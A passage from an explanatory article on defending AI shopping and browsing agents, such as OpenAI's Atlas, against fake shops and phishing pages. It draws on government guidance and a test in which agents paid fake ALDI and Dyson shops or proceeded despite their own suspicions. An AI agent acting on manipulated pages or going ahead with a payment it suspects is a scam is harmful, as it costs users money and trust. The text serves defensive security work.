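National security agencies have gone further than OpenAI. On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) gives the main advice, which is never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. An organization following that advice would be unlikely to let an agent pay unknown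 shops.

InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) adds that the agencies want agents to use temporary credentials, which are less useful to a thief because they expire, and to get human approval for high-impact actions. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the agencies as asking organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

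The agencies are more cautious than OpenAI about borrowing from human practice. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary, says they warn that oversight designed for people may not work well for agents. For example, Atlas is designed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and OpenAI tells users to check each request carefully. But people tire of approving requests, and a request to pay a fake shop shows only what the scammer wrote. The browser would help more by adding facts the shop doesn't control, such as when its web address was registered and whether the user has bought there before.

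### One agent's report for every user

The closest match to the reporting button would be a system in which one agent's suspicion blocks a page for everyone. OpenAI does something related when it retrains Atlas against new attacks and sends the updated model to all users. It says this training can include techniques seen in real attacks. But the company has to find the attack itself, and retraining takes longer than adding a page to a blocklist.

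Agents could supply the reports, since models can usually identify a scam site when asked, even one that has fooled them. A developer could have an agent ask itself whether the site is a scam after each visit to an unfamiliar shop and report any suspicion to a central system. The system would need a second check, as the company's reporting button did, because models flag some honest sites and a dishonest seller could try to get a competitor blocked.

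Reporting works among employees partly because an email that fools one person will strike another as odd. Copies of one model are much more alike than employees are. If a scam page fools an agent in 80% of runs, and the other 20% lead to a report, ten visits will produce at least one report 89% of the time. If the page fools the agent every time and the agent suspects nothing afterward, no visit will produce a report. A developer could reduce this risk by having a different model review a sample of the pages where agents made payments.

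### Buying from a stranger

These protections work poorly when the harmful action is exactly what the user asked for. In the fake ALDI shop, the agent is supposed to buy the television. A passkey doesn't help, because the shop doesn't need the user to log in anywhere. A check on outgoing information finds only a name, an address and a card number, which an honest shop would also need. Reducing the agent's privileges to those of the page's author would stop the payment, but it would also stop every purchase from an unfamiliar honest shop.

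In SCAM, a vault that released passwords only to the right site would have protected the agents that encountered the fake Microsoft page, but not the one that bought a vacuum cleaner from the fake Dyson shop.

The size of the gap depends on the agent's work. The test by Wu and colleagues consisted largely of shopping and similar consumer tasks, and the great majority of the runs in which agents went ahead despite a concern involved payments. Tying passwords to sites would have prevented very few of those failures. An agent that handles office email and logins all day would benefit much more.

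A developer can still limit the damage from payment scams by having the agent pay only by methods that let the user dispute the charge, or buy only from approved sellers and ask the user about the rest. A list of large retailers would be enough for many purchases, but it would exclude small honest shops and would not protect against a dishonest seller on an approved marketplace.

Transaction caps and withheld credentials cannot prevent harm that involves no payment or password. A user may ask an agent which supplement is safe to take with her medication, or whether a landlord is reputable, and act on the answer herself. If the agent finds a page of invented reviews, her only protection is for the agent to check the claims before it answers.
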